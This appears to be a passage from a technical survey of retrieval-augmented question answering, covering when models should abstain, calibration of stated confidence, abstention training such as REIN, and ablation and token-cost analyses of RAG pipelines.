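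Another search is worthwhile if it might change the decision and takes little enough time and money. Suppose c = 3 and the system is 60% confident in its draft. Answering now would lose an average of 0.6 points, so it should not answer yet. Suppose one more search is equally likely to raise its confidence to 95% or lower it to 25%. At 95% the system answers and earns an average of 0.8 points, and at 25% it abstains. The search is therefore worth an average of 0.4 points, minus the value of the time and money it takes. If wrong answers carried no penalty, the system would give its draft at either confidence level, and the search would help only if it found a better answer.

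### Why models guess

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering falls to zero, and even a 1% chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring is why models still guess after training that aims to stop them. Of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but an abstention may still score below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

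Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it gets 64 right and 36 wrong on average, while an otherwise identical model that abstains on those 40 gets 60 right. The usual scores count only right answers, so the guessing model ranks higher, and developers who optimise for these scores favour guessing. If each wrong answer instead loses one point (c = 1), the guessing model scores 28 and the abstaining one 60.

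The argument also applies to models that search, because a benchmark that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing. It applies to reinforcement learning too. In Search-R1's training, for example, abstaining earned no more than giving a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues trace the errors themselves to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the resulting model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

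They propose stating the confidence threshold in each question. If the instructions tell the model to answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer should lose t / (1 − t) points. This is the rule above in reverse, so a threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). Graders can then check whether a model abstains more as the threshold rises. They argue for this scoring but don't test it, so the paper doesn't show how much guessing it would prevent.

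Artificial Analysis (2025) gave a similar reason for penalising wrong answers in *AA-Omniscience*. The benchmark's net score corresponds to c = 1 and a threshold of 50%. At launch in November 2025, all but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than correct ones.

### Judging whether the evidence is sufficient

To apply the threshold, the system needs an estimate of p, which it can base partly on whether the retrieved documents contain enough information to answer the question. For the Mother Love Bone question, the paragraph about the band is relevant but insufficient, because it identifies Andrew Wood but doesn't name his earlier band. The table shows three ways to use a judgement of whether the documents are sufficient.

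| Work | What makes the judgement | What happens when evidence is missing | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sufficient Context* | A language model that labels the documents sufficient or insufficient | The label helps the system choose whether to abstain | 2–10% fewer hallucinations among the questions answered |
| ReflectiveRAG | A small language model | The system rewrites the query and searches again | 2.7 points in exact match |
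| Eval-RAR | The answering model, after each search | The model names what is missing and searches for it | 5.3 points in exact match from rewarding the evaluations |

*Sufficient Context* (2024), from Google Research, is the only one of the three that deals directly with abstention. Its method worked with Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. But models often hallucinated even when the documents were sufficient, and a model may answer correctly from memory when they are not, so the sufficiency label is best treated as one input to the estimate of p.

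In *ReflectiveRAG*, Verma, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use a small model to check repeatedly whether the evidence is sufficient and to reformulate the query when it isn't. A separate filter removes redundant and off-topic passages. They tested the system on three question sets, with 50 million web pages added as distractors. It beat strong existing systems and added only 18 milliseconds of delay. Both parts contributed to the 2.7-point gain, so the sufficiency check accounts for only some of it.

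In *Eval-RAR*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters to write an evaluation after every search. Each evaluation either identifies the evidence that supports an answer or describes what is still missing. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, or 0.1 if the final answer is wrong but the correct one appears in an evaluation.

That small reward raised average exact match over seven question sets from 36.0% to 41.3%, and from 33.1% to 41.2% on HotpotQA. The best alternative was AutoRefine, a similar system that rewrites retrieved documents instead of evaluating them. It averaged 40.5%, less than one point below Eval-RAR.

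The reward does not measure how well the model judges whether it has enough evidence. A model that correctly reports missing evidence earns nothing for saying so, while one that mentions the right answer in passing earns 0.1. Training also raised the number of searches per question from about 1.1 to more than 2.2, so some of the gain probably came from finding more documents. The results for ReflectiveRAG and Eval-RAR show that these checks can help a system search better, but not that they help it decide when to give up, because exact match counts an abstention as an error.

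### Better confidence, fewer abstentions

Another way to estimate p is to ask the model how confident it is. In 2025, two research groups tested how reasoning affects a model's handling of uncertainty, and their results seem to conflict.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six question sets. Each model answered every question and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons.

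One of these measures is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers at level b and N is the total. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives the change from the non-reasoning model to the reasoning one for two pairs of 32-billion-parameter models. NonambigQA is a set of unambiguous questions from Natural Questions.

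| Models | Question set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | TriviaQA | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | NonambigQA | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | NonambigQA | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |

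With reasoning, stated confidence became more accurate even where the answers did not. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct chose a confidence level around 85% or 95% for more than four-fifths of the questions. With c = 3, a 75% threshold would accept nearly all of those answers. If the model answered every question, it would lose an average of 0.13 points per question, which is worse than never answering. The reasoning model spread its confidence more widely, and above 60% its stated confidence closely matched its accuracy, but it rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

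Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to habits such as considering alternatives and backtracking. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning traces progressed and worsened when the researchers removed those habits from the traces. The cleanest test would be their comparison of Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. But the results with reasoning on are identical in every column to those of a different model, QwQ, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error.

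*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline questions that have no definite answer. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 such questions. Some lack a crucial detail, such as a dog's weight when the user asks how much prednisone to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. Others rest on false premises, ask for opinions or concern events after the model's training. The main measure is the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Pointing out the problem or asking for the missing detail counts as abstaining.

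DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B are reasoning models made from Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, respectively. In a comparison of each with its original model, reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training targets. When a problem lacked a necessary detail, the reasoning model often invented it and solved the completed problem.

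Training can change a model in other ways, so Kirichenko and colleagues also varied the length of s1.1's reasoning by cutting it off at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the limit rose, accuracy on answerable questions improved, while abstention stayed flat on one mathematics dataset and fell on another. The distilled DeepSeek model showed the same trend, but results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

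Both findings can hold because the experiments measured different behaviour:

- **The questions:** Yoon and colleagues' questions all have answers, so the model only has to judge whether its own answer is right. On *AbstentionBench*, it has to notice that the question is faulty.
- **The request:** Yoon and colleagues told every model to reason about its confidence and then state it. Three of the six reasoning models rarely did that reasoning despite the instruction, so the researchers forced them to do it within the trace. On *AbstentionBench*, the model normally has to volunteer its doubts.
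- **The decision:** A model can be well calibrated and still never abstain. If it is 55% confident in every answer and right 55% of the time, its calibration error is zero, but with c = 3 it should not answer any of the questions.

The traces on *AbstentionBench* support this explanation. They contained more expressions of uncertainty than the final answers, which were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Part of the problem is therefore turning uncertainty into a decision to abstain. Reinforcement learning may contribute. In Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version from each stage of training, abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

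A system can avoid part of the problem by having the model output its confidence and then applying the threshold itself. A system prompt that described when to abstain increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions. Neither method guarantees that the model will detect a false premise.

More reasoning also does not always make stated confidence more accurate. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated experts' confidence in scientific statements at several thinking budgets. On statements from the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, the model's overconfidence rose from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% with 384 tokens. On a set from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens. These tests keep the model fixed,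 so they isolate the effect of reasoning better than most of Yoon and colleagues' comparisons. But estimating experts' confidence is a different task from a model judging its own answers.

### Training a model to abstain

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, train a model to judge its draft and to abstain when it is unlikely to find the answer. Training on one question works like this:

1. The model writes 16 outputs. Each contains reasoning that leads to a draft, a reflection that calls the draft correct, wrong or uncertain, and either a final answer or "I don't know".
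2. A reflection earns a reward if it judges the draft correctly and a penalty if it doesn't.
3. If at least one of the 16 final answers is correct, correct answers earn a reward and abstentions a penalty.
4. If none is correct, abstentions earn a reward.

A separate, larger reward for correct answers keeps the model from abstaining too readily. After training, the model needs only one output per question and no reference answer.

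The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on two mathematics sets (GSM8K and MATH) and two sets of commonsense and science questions (StrategyQA and ARC-Challenge). The "reflection only" version was trained the same way but without the abstention reward, and it answers every question. The wrong-answer rates are calculated from the published accuracy and the share of questions answered.

| Question set | Accuracy: untrained | Reflection only | REIN | Wrong-answer rate: untrained | Reflection only | REIN |
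|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.1% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 20.9% | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| MATH | 41.2% | 51.2% | 50.9% | 58.8% | 48.8% | 32.6% |
| StrategyQA | 64.3% | 70.3% | 69.2% | 35.7% | 29.7% | 21.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 74.8% | 82.1% | 80.9% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 12.6% |

The abstention reward lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points and wrong answers by 5 to 16 points. On these four sets, it is worthwhile whenever c is above about 0.23. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar on three of the sets, but on ARC-Challenge accuracy fell by 2.6 points and wrong answers by 2.4 points.

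Averaged over the four sets, REIN cut Qwen2.5-7B's wrong-answer rate from 35.2% to 18.9%, a reduction of 46%. The paper's headline figure of 58–72% refers to the share of wrong drafts that the reflection calls correct. If wrong answers did no harm, S²R would be preferable, because it averaged 74.1% accuracy compared with REIN's 71.5%. S²R trains a model to verify and correct itself, and it answered every question. REIN becomes the better choice once c, the penalty for a wrong answer, exceeds about 0.37.

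When the model did three rounds of reflection and correction instead of one, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 85.0% to 77.9%. Its wrong-answer rate rose from 8.8% to 10.5%, even though it endorsed fewer wrong drafts.

The training rule also does not depend on how harmful a wrong answer is. If the model gets a question right once in 16 attempts, REIN penalises abstention, although with c = 3 the model should abstain unless it is right more than 12 times in 16. Most of the model's abstentions were still reasonable. On GSM8K, 82.6% of them were on questions it never got right in 64 attempts, and it abstained on 71.3% of such questions.

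It is uncertain how well this carries over to factual questions answered from documents. All the training used GSM8K, the main tests involved no retrieval, and the two main models were not reasoning models before this training. Huang and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, but the figures they give for it before training are identical to those for Llama-3.1-8B, so its improvement is hard to judge.

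### Guess rates of current models

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* but has a high guess rate. The other rates in the table are from October 2026.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
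| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

These figures come from different models at different settings, so they can't show whether reasoning raised or lowered any of the rates. In one comparison within a single model, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy was 66% at extra-high effort and no higher at maximum effort.

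Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a net score of 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 a net score of 48. These scores and the guess rates imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Opus answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. Opus is therefore the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a correct one. Argon guessed least, but its net score was not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

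## Whole pipelines: gains, ablations and cost

Complete pipelines often beat simpler systems, but few published tests show that reasoning caused the gain. Added steps usually bring extra searches, extra model calls or new prompts, and any of these can raise accuracy. In tests that separate these causes, much of the improvement comes from better retrieval and from checks that start a new search. Several added steps lowered accuracy.

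### What a fair test holds fixed

A fair test of reasoning at one step changes only that step and keeps the retriever, the passages, the final model and the total number of tokens fixed. Otherwise, new passages or a larger helper model's knowledge may explain the improvement, as in CheckRLM. A pipeline that calls a model six times should have to beat a majority vote over six plain answers. The total also has to include the tokens used by every helper model, some of which were left out of LiR³AG's reported savings.

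When reasoning is meant to find better passages, a test can't hold the passages fixed, but it can fix the token budget. The result then shows whether reasoning is a good use of that budget, but not whether the model uses its evidence better.

The benefits of different steps can overlap, so testing each one alone is not enough. In *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, Chong (2026) tested all 16 combinations of four optional steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and grok-4.3 answered 24 questions about long public documents such as the EU's AI Act, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The table gives the average score for some of the combinations.

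| Steps added | Quality | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.60 | 78 |
| Splitting the question into several searches | 3.79 | 115 |
| Looking up sections in the table of contents | 3.90 | 107 |
| Completeness check | 4.31 | 169 |
| Completeness check and split searches | 4.04 | 238 |
| Completeness check and contents lookup | 4.29 | 206 |
| All four | 4.35 | 175 |

The completeness check divides the question into parts, looks for each part in the draft, and searches again for whatever is missing. It added 0.51 points on average when the contents lookup was off and 0.27 when it was on. The gain was probably smaller with the lookup on because both steps fill some of the same gaps. The check also seems less effective with split searches, but this may be chance, because each combination ran only once and the averages have standard errors of about 0.1.

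The check's results do not show that longer deliberation improves accuracy. A small ordinary model, Llama 3.1 8B, did the checking, and the new searches brought in passages that the other versions did not have. The version with the check also took about twice as long as the basic pipeline, and Chong did not test the basic pipeline with the same number of tokens used in another way.

### How step errors compound

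Losses of evidence compound across steps, as reasoning errors do. If a filter, an extractor and a note-taking step each keep the needed evidence 95% of the time, independently, then all three keep it about 86% of the time (0.95³). If the question needs two facts and each can be lost separately, both survive about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Real steps are not independent, so the 86% could be anywhere from 85%, if the steps always fail on different questions, to 95%, if they always fail on the same ones.

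Cleaner evidence has to make up for these losses. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly when the raw passages contain the evidence and none when they don't. If filtering keeps the evidence in 86% of cases, the model must answer 82% of those correctly to break even.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) measured such losses in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered 100 patients' questions and 100 exam-style cases, with and without retrieval, and 18 medical experts made 80,502 annotations on the 800 answers. Of the 16 passages retrieved per question, only 22% (about 3.5) were relevant, and the 16 together supported only 33% of the statements a complete answer needed. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant passages per question and Llama 1.2, and both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones.

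Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The share of answers without a factual error fell by 6 points from 68% for GPT-4o, and by 1 point from 39.5% for Llama. With retrieval, GPT-4o still covered 62% of the required statements that no passage supported, evidently from memory.

### Filtering and rewriting in medicine

Kim and colleagues then tested two fixes on five sets of medical exam questions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the experts' relevance labels to filter passages, and used the model's first answer as a new search query. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with 32 retrieved passages.

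| Question set | No documents | Plain RAG | Filter only | New query only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 70.2% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| MMLU (medical) | 73.8% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 77.2% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (medical) | 62.0% | 64.2% | 60.2% | 61.8% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 63.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 21.8% |

Using both repairs together worked better than using either alone on every dataset, but plain RAG outperformed the combination on MMLU-Pro. The filter alone also lowered accuracy on MedXpertQA. With GPT-4o and a single retrieved passage, it lowered accuracy on MedMCQA from 78.2% to 74.2%.

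The paper's headline gain of 12 points on MedMCQA is measured against a baseline with no retrieval. Plain RAG accounts for 9.2 of those points, and the repairs add the other 2.8. Reasoning may have contributed through the new query, since the model has to work out a first answer before it searches again. The filter's contribution comes from training on expert labels.

Retrieval often adds little in medicine, so a pipeline that beats plain RAG may still be no better than the model alone. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten question sets, and retrieval usually changed the results by only 1 or 2 points. On the multiple-choice sets, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.8% without documents and between 77.3% and 80.9% with them, depending on the collection. *PubMed Reasoner* (2026) also reports that plain RAG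 did worse than no retrieval on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Its own system, which plans and refines its searches, scored 3.1 points above the GPT model alone.

### Self-MedRAG

Ryan, Gumilang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-MedRAG*, added a loop of checking and searching:

1. The system merges the results of a keyword search and a search by meaning.
2. A DeepSeek model writes an answer and a rationale.
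3. A checker compares each statement in the rationale with the passages.
4. If the passages support at least 70% of the statements, the system returns the answer. Otherwise it adds the unsupported statements to the query and starts again.

They tested the system on 1,000 questions from PubMedQA and MedQA, leaving out PubMedQA questions whose answer was "maybe".

| Version | PubMedQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
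| Keyword search only | 66.8% | 41.7% |
| Search by meaning only | 67.9% | 43.3% |
| Both searches merged | 69.1% | 80.0% |
| Merged, with RoBERTa as checker | 79.8% | 83.3% |
| Merged, with Llama 3.1 8B as checker | 78.8% | 82.9% |

The loop added 10.7 points on PubMedQA and 3.3 on MedQA. RoBERTa, a small classifier that writes no text, did slightly better than Llama as the checker, so the gain does not depend on a checker that reasons. The loop also gave DeepSeek more passages and more attempts, which may explain some of the gain. A fair control would repeat the search and the answer equally often without using the checker's verdicts.

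Some of the figures are hard to accept. Merging two searches that each gave about 42% on MedQA supposedly raised accuracy to 80%. In Kim and colleagues' test, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.2% on MedQA without any documents, so something other than retrieval probably held back the single-search versions. Ryan and colleagues' second-round figures, 83.3% on PubMedQA and 86.1% on MedQA, are also higher than the final results in the table.

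### Reason and Verify

Khan, Rodriguez and Queudot (2026), in *Reason and Verify*, added steps one by one to a pipeline with Llama-3-8B. They used 618 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical set, and 500 from PubMedQA.

| Version | BioASQ | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| With a written rationale before the answer | 85.8% | 73.0% |
| With reranking as well | 87.4% | 72.5% |
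| With worked examples chosen for each question as well | 89.1% | 71.0% |

Adding the rationale is one of the cleaner tests of reasoning in a whole pipeline, because the answering model and the search method stay the same. It gained about 22 correct answers on BioASQ and 15 on PubMedQA, but made outputs longer. On PubMedQA, each later step lowered accuracy slightly. A fixed set of four worked examples lowered it far more, from 73.0% to 47.5% when used without reranking.

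Verification contributed nothing to these scores, because the system returns the same answer however GPT-4o labels the statements in each rationale. GPT-4o sorts them into eight categories, such as "false" or "implicitly supported", and may label too many as supported. On four sample answers, it rated an average of 94% of the statements as supported, while two human annotators gave 85% and 65%. GPT-4o also rewrote the search query for about a tenth of the questions, but Khan and colleagues did not test that step separately.

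A check that can remove claims may be useful even when it finds no new evidence. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) reports that turning off such checks in tests at a scientific facility barely changed how much of the expected content the answers covered, but raised unsupported claims by 6 to 9 points. The tests used only 19 questions.

### A cheap filter and a stronger final model

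HiFi-RAG reverses the idea of putting the strongest reasoner in the middle. It won the closed-source static evaluation for text answers in a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Nuengsigkapian (2025), in *HiFi-RAG*, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash for the intermediate work and saves Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs four to six times as much, for the answer:

1. Flash turns the user's question into one or two search queries.
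2. It reads the search previews and drops about a third of the pages.
3. It reads the title and first 200 characters of each section, drops about 60% of the sections and ranks the rest.
4. Pro drafts an answer, then revises it to match the style and length of three examples.
5. Flash identifies the sources that support the answer.

This division of labour is plausible because Flash only has to judge relevance, while Pro has to combine the evidence. But a section can easily be missed if its answer comes after the first 200 characters. Nuengsigkapian did not test the opposite arrangement, or either model with reasoning turned off, so we can't tell from the award whether the arrangement or the reasoning helped.

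Another limitation is that both scores measure how similar an answer is to a reference answer, not whether it is true. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the two share, in order. DeBERTaScore compares them using a language model's internal representations, so it tolerates paraphrase. If the reference is "Andrew Wood sang for Malfunkshun before Mother Love Bone", replacing "Malfunkshun" with "Pearl Jam" makes the sentence false but still gives a ROUGE-L of 0.84. The correct one-word answer, "Malfunkshun", scores 0.20.

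The table gives ROUGE-L on 100 of the competition's practice questions and on Test2025, a set of 100 questions about events after the models' training data ends.

| Version | Practice questions | Test2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no search | 0.229 | 0.202 |
| Better prompt, no search | 0.259 | 0.277 |
| With search | 0.266 | 0.292 |
| With search and both filters | 0.270 | 0.303 |
| With rewritten queries as well | not reported | 0.290 |
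| Full system, with the revised answer | 0.274 | 0.318 |

About two-thirds of the total gain on both sets comes from the better prompt, which adds no information. On Test2025, search added only 0.015, compared with 0.028 from revising the style, even though search should determine whether many answers are true. Rewriting the queries lowered the score.

Nuengsigkapian also tried a checker that looked for hallucinations in the answers. The answers seemed better when read, but both scores fell, probably because the checker changed their wording. A full search agent cost ten times as much and did not improve ROUGE-L.

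Quite different designs won other awards in the same competition. Ran, Alaofi and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at the MMU-RAG NeurIPS 2025 Competition*, adjust the retrieval strategy to how complex the question is and whether the evidence is sufficient. Fever and Aslam (2026), in *NightFeats @ MMU-RAGent NeurIPS 2025*, add a step that reconciles contradictions between sources. People and a language model both rated their system above two commercial models, and they argue that such ratings reward different qualities than automatic similarity scores do.

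### Reranking or longer reasoning

Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026), in *Rerank Before You Reason*, asked whether a search agent should spend tokens on ordering its search results or on longer reasoning. To compare the two, they define effective token cost (ETC):

ETC = N + αC + βO

N is the number of new input tokens. C is the number of cached input tokens, which the model processed in an earlier turn and can reuse with less computation. O is the number of output tokens, including the reasoning trace. The researchers set α between 0.1 and 0.5 and β between 3 and 7 to reflect typical differences in price and speed.

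The experiments tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions. After each search, the agent received five documents, either the retriever's top five or the best five after reranking a longer list. In most runs, the reranker was the same model at low effort. The table shows gpt-oss-20b's results, with costs calculated from the published token counts at α = 0.1 and β = 5.

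| Agent's effort | Documents reranked per search | Accuracy | ETC per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 17.3% | 9,000 |
| Medium | None | 35.6% | 89,000 |
| Medium | 20, by a small model without reasoning | 43.1% | 130,000 |
| Low | 50 | 25.7% | 137,000 |
| Medium | 20 | 43.4% | 263,000 |
| High | None | 41.4% | 315,000 |
| High | 20 | 52.7% | 641,000 |
| Medium | 50 | 49.1% | 808,000 |

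Medium effort with 20 reranked documents cost less than high effort without reranking and was at least as accurate. Its two-point lead in accuracy is uncertain because each setting was run only once. When the researchers repeated one setting of the 120b model five times, accuracy ranged from 50.7% to 54.0%.

However, the advice in the paper's title does not hold at every effort level. Starting from low effort, it is best to increase reasoning first. Moving to medium effort added 18 points for 80,000 effective tokens, while reranking 50 documents added 8 points for 128,000. As in the earlier BrowseComp-Plus tests, more effort also meant more searches (about 14 per question instead of 2). High effort with 20 reranked documents was more accurate than medium effort with 50 and used fewer effective tokens.

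Reranking did not always require reasoning either. At medium effort, a 0.6-billion-parameter model that scored each document without reasoning matched gpt-oss-20b as a reranker, at half the total cost. This fits the earlier finding that pointwise rerankers do well without a reasoning trace. At high effort, though, accuracy was 48.4% with the small reranker and 52.7% with the larger one.

With the 120b model, high effort without reranking used about 1.28 million effective tokens per question, compared with 205,000 for medium effort with 20 reranked documents. Most of this gap arose because the long high-effort runs reached the model's context limit, and the system then had to reprocess most of the history instead of reusing it. At the smaller model's caching rate, high effort would have used about 225,000 effective tokens. High effort also took 185 seconds per question, compared with 16 for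 medium effort with reranking.

### Added steps under a fixed budget

McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, gave six models the same limits on searches and output tokens. On HotpotQA, adding search by meaning and reranking to a keyword search raised accuracy by an average of 9.3 points. Telling the models to review their progress periodically raised it by 4.7. The reasoning model o4-mini gained about 1 point or less from each addition, perhaps because it already answered more than 90% of the questions correctly.

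On the harder 2WikiMultiHopQA, adding the progress reviews to a version that already planned its searches raised accuracy from 38.1% to 63.2% for o4-mini. It lowered accuracy for all five other models, including a drop from 35.8% to 20.6% for Gemma 3 27B. All the models shared one prompt, so prompts written for each model might reduce the losses.

Using more tokens on search can be worthwhile when it finds evidence that a single search misses. In *AgenticRAG* (2026), an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 2.6 times as many tokens as a single search on BRIGHT and raised the share of relevant documents found in first place from 8.4% to 49.6%. The benefit was much smaller in *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), where letting a system adapt to feedback took 3.68 times as many tokens and added 1.66 points of F1, with an uncertainty range from −0.27 to 3.65.

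### A worked cost example

Suppose a search returns 20 passages of 200 tokens each. The question and instructions take 100 tokens, and so does the final answer. A reasoning filter reads the passages one at a time, writes 150 tokens about each and keeps five. The model then reasons for 500 tokens before drafting the answer, and a checker writes 400 tokens about the draft. An output token costs five times as much as an input token, and nothing is cached.

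| Step | Input tokens | Output tokens | ETC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 20 passages | 6,000 | 3,000 | 21,000 |
| Draft from five passages | 1,100 | 600 | 4,100 |
| Check the draft | 1,200 | 400 | 3,200 |
| Whole pipeline | 8,300 | 4,000 | 28,300 |
| Plain RAG with all 20 passages | 4,100 | 100 | 4,600 |

The pipeline costs about six times as much as plain RAG, and the filter accounts for three-quarters of the total. With the same budget of 28,300, plain RAG could produce six answers for a majority vote, or one answer after reading all 20 passages and reasoning for more than 4,700 tokens. A fair test would compare the pipeline with both alternatives.

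The filter is also the easiest place to save. If it writes a single token per passage instead of a reasoning trace, it uses 6,100 effective tokens and the whole pipeline uses 13,400. Running the reasoning filter on a model that costs a fifth as much, roughly the price difference in HiFi-RAG, instead brings the total to the equivalent of 11,500. If the original pipeline is 5 points more accurate than plain RAG, each additional correct answer takes 474,000 effective tokens. With the single-token filter, it takes 176,000 if the accuracy gain stays the same.
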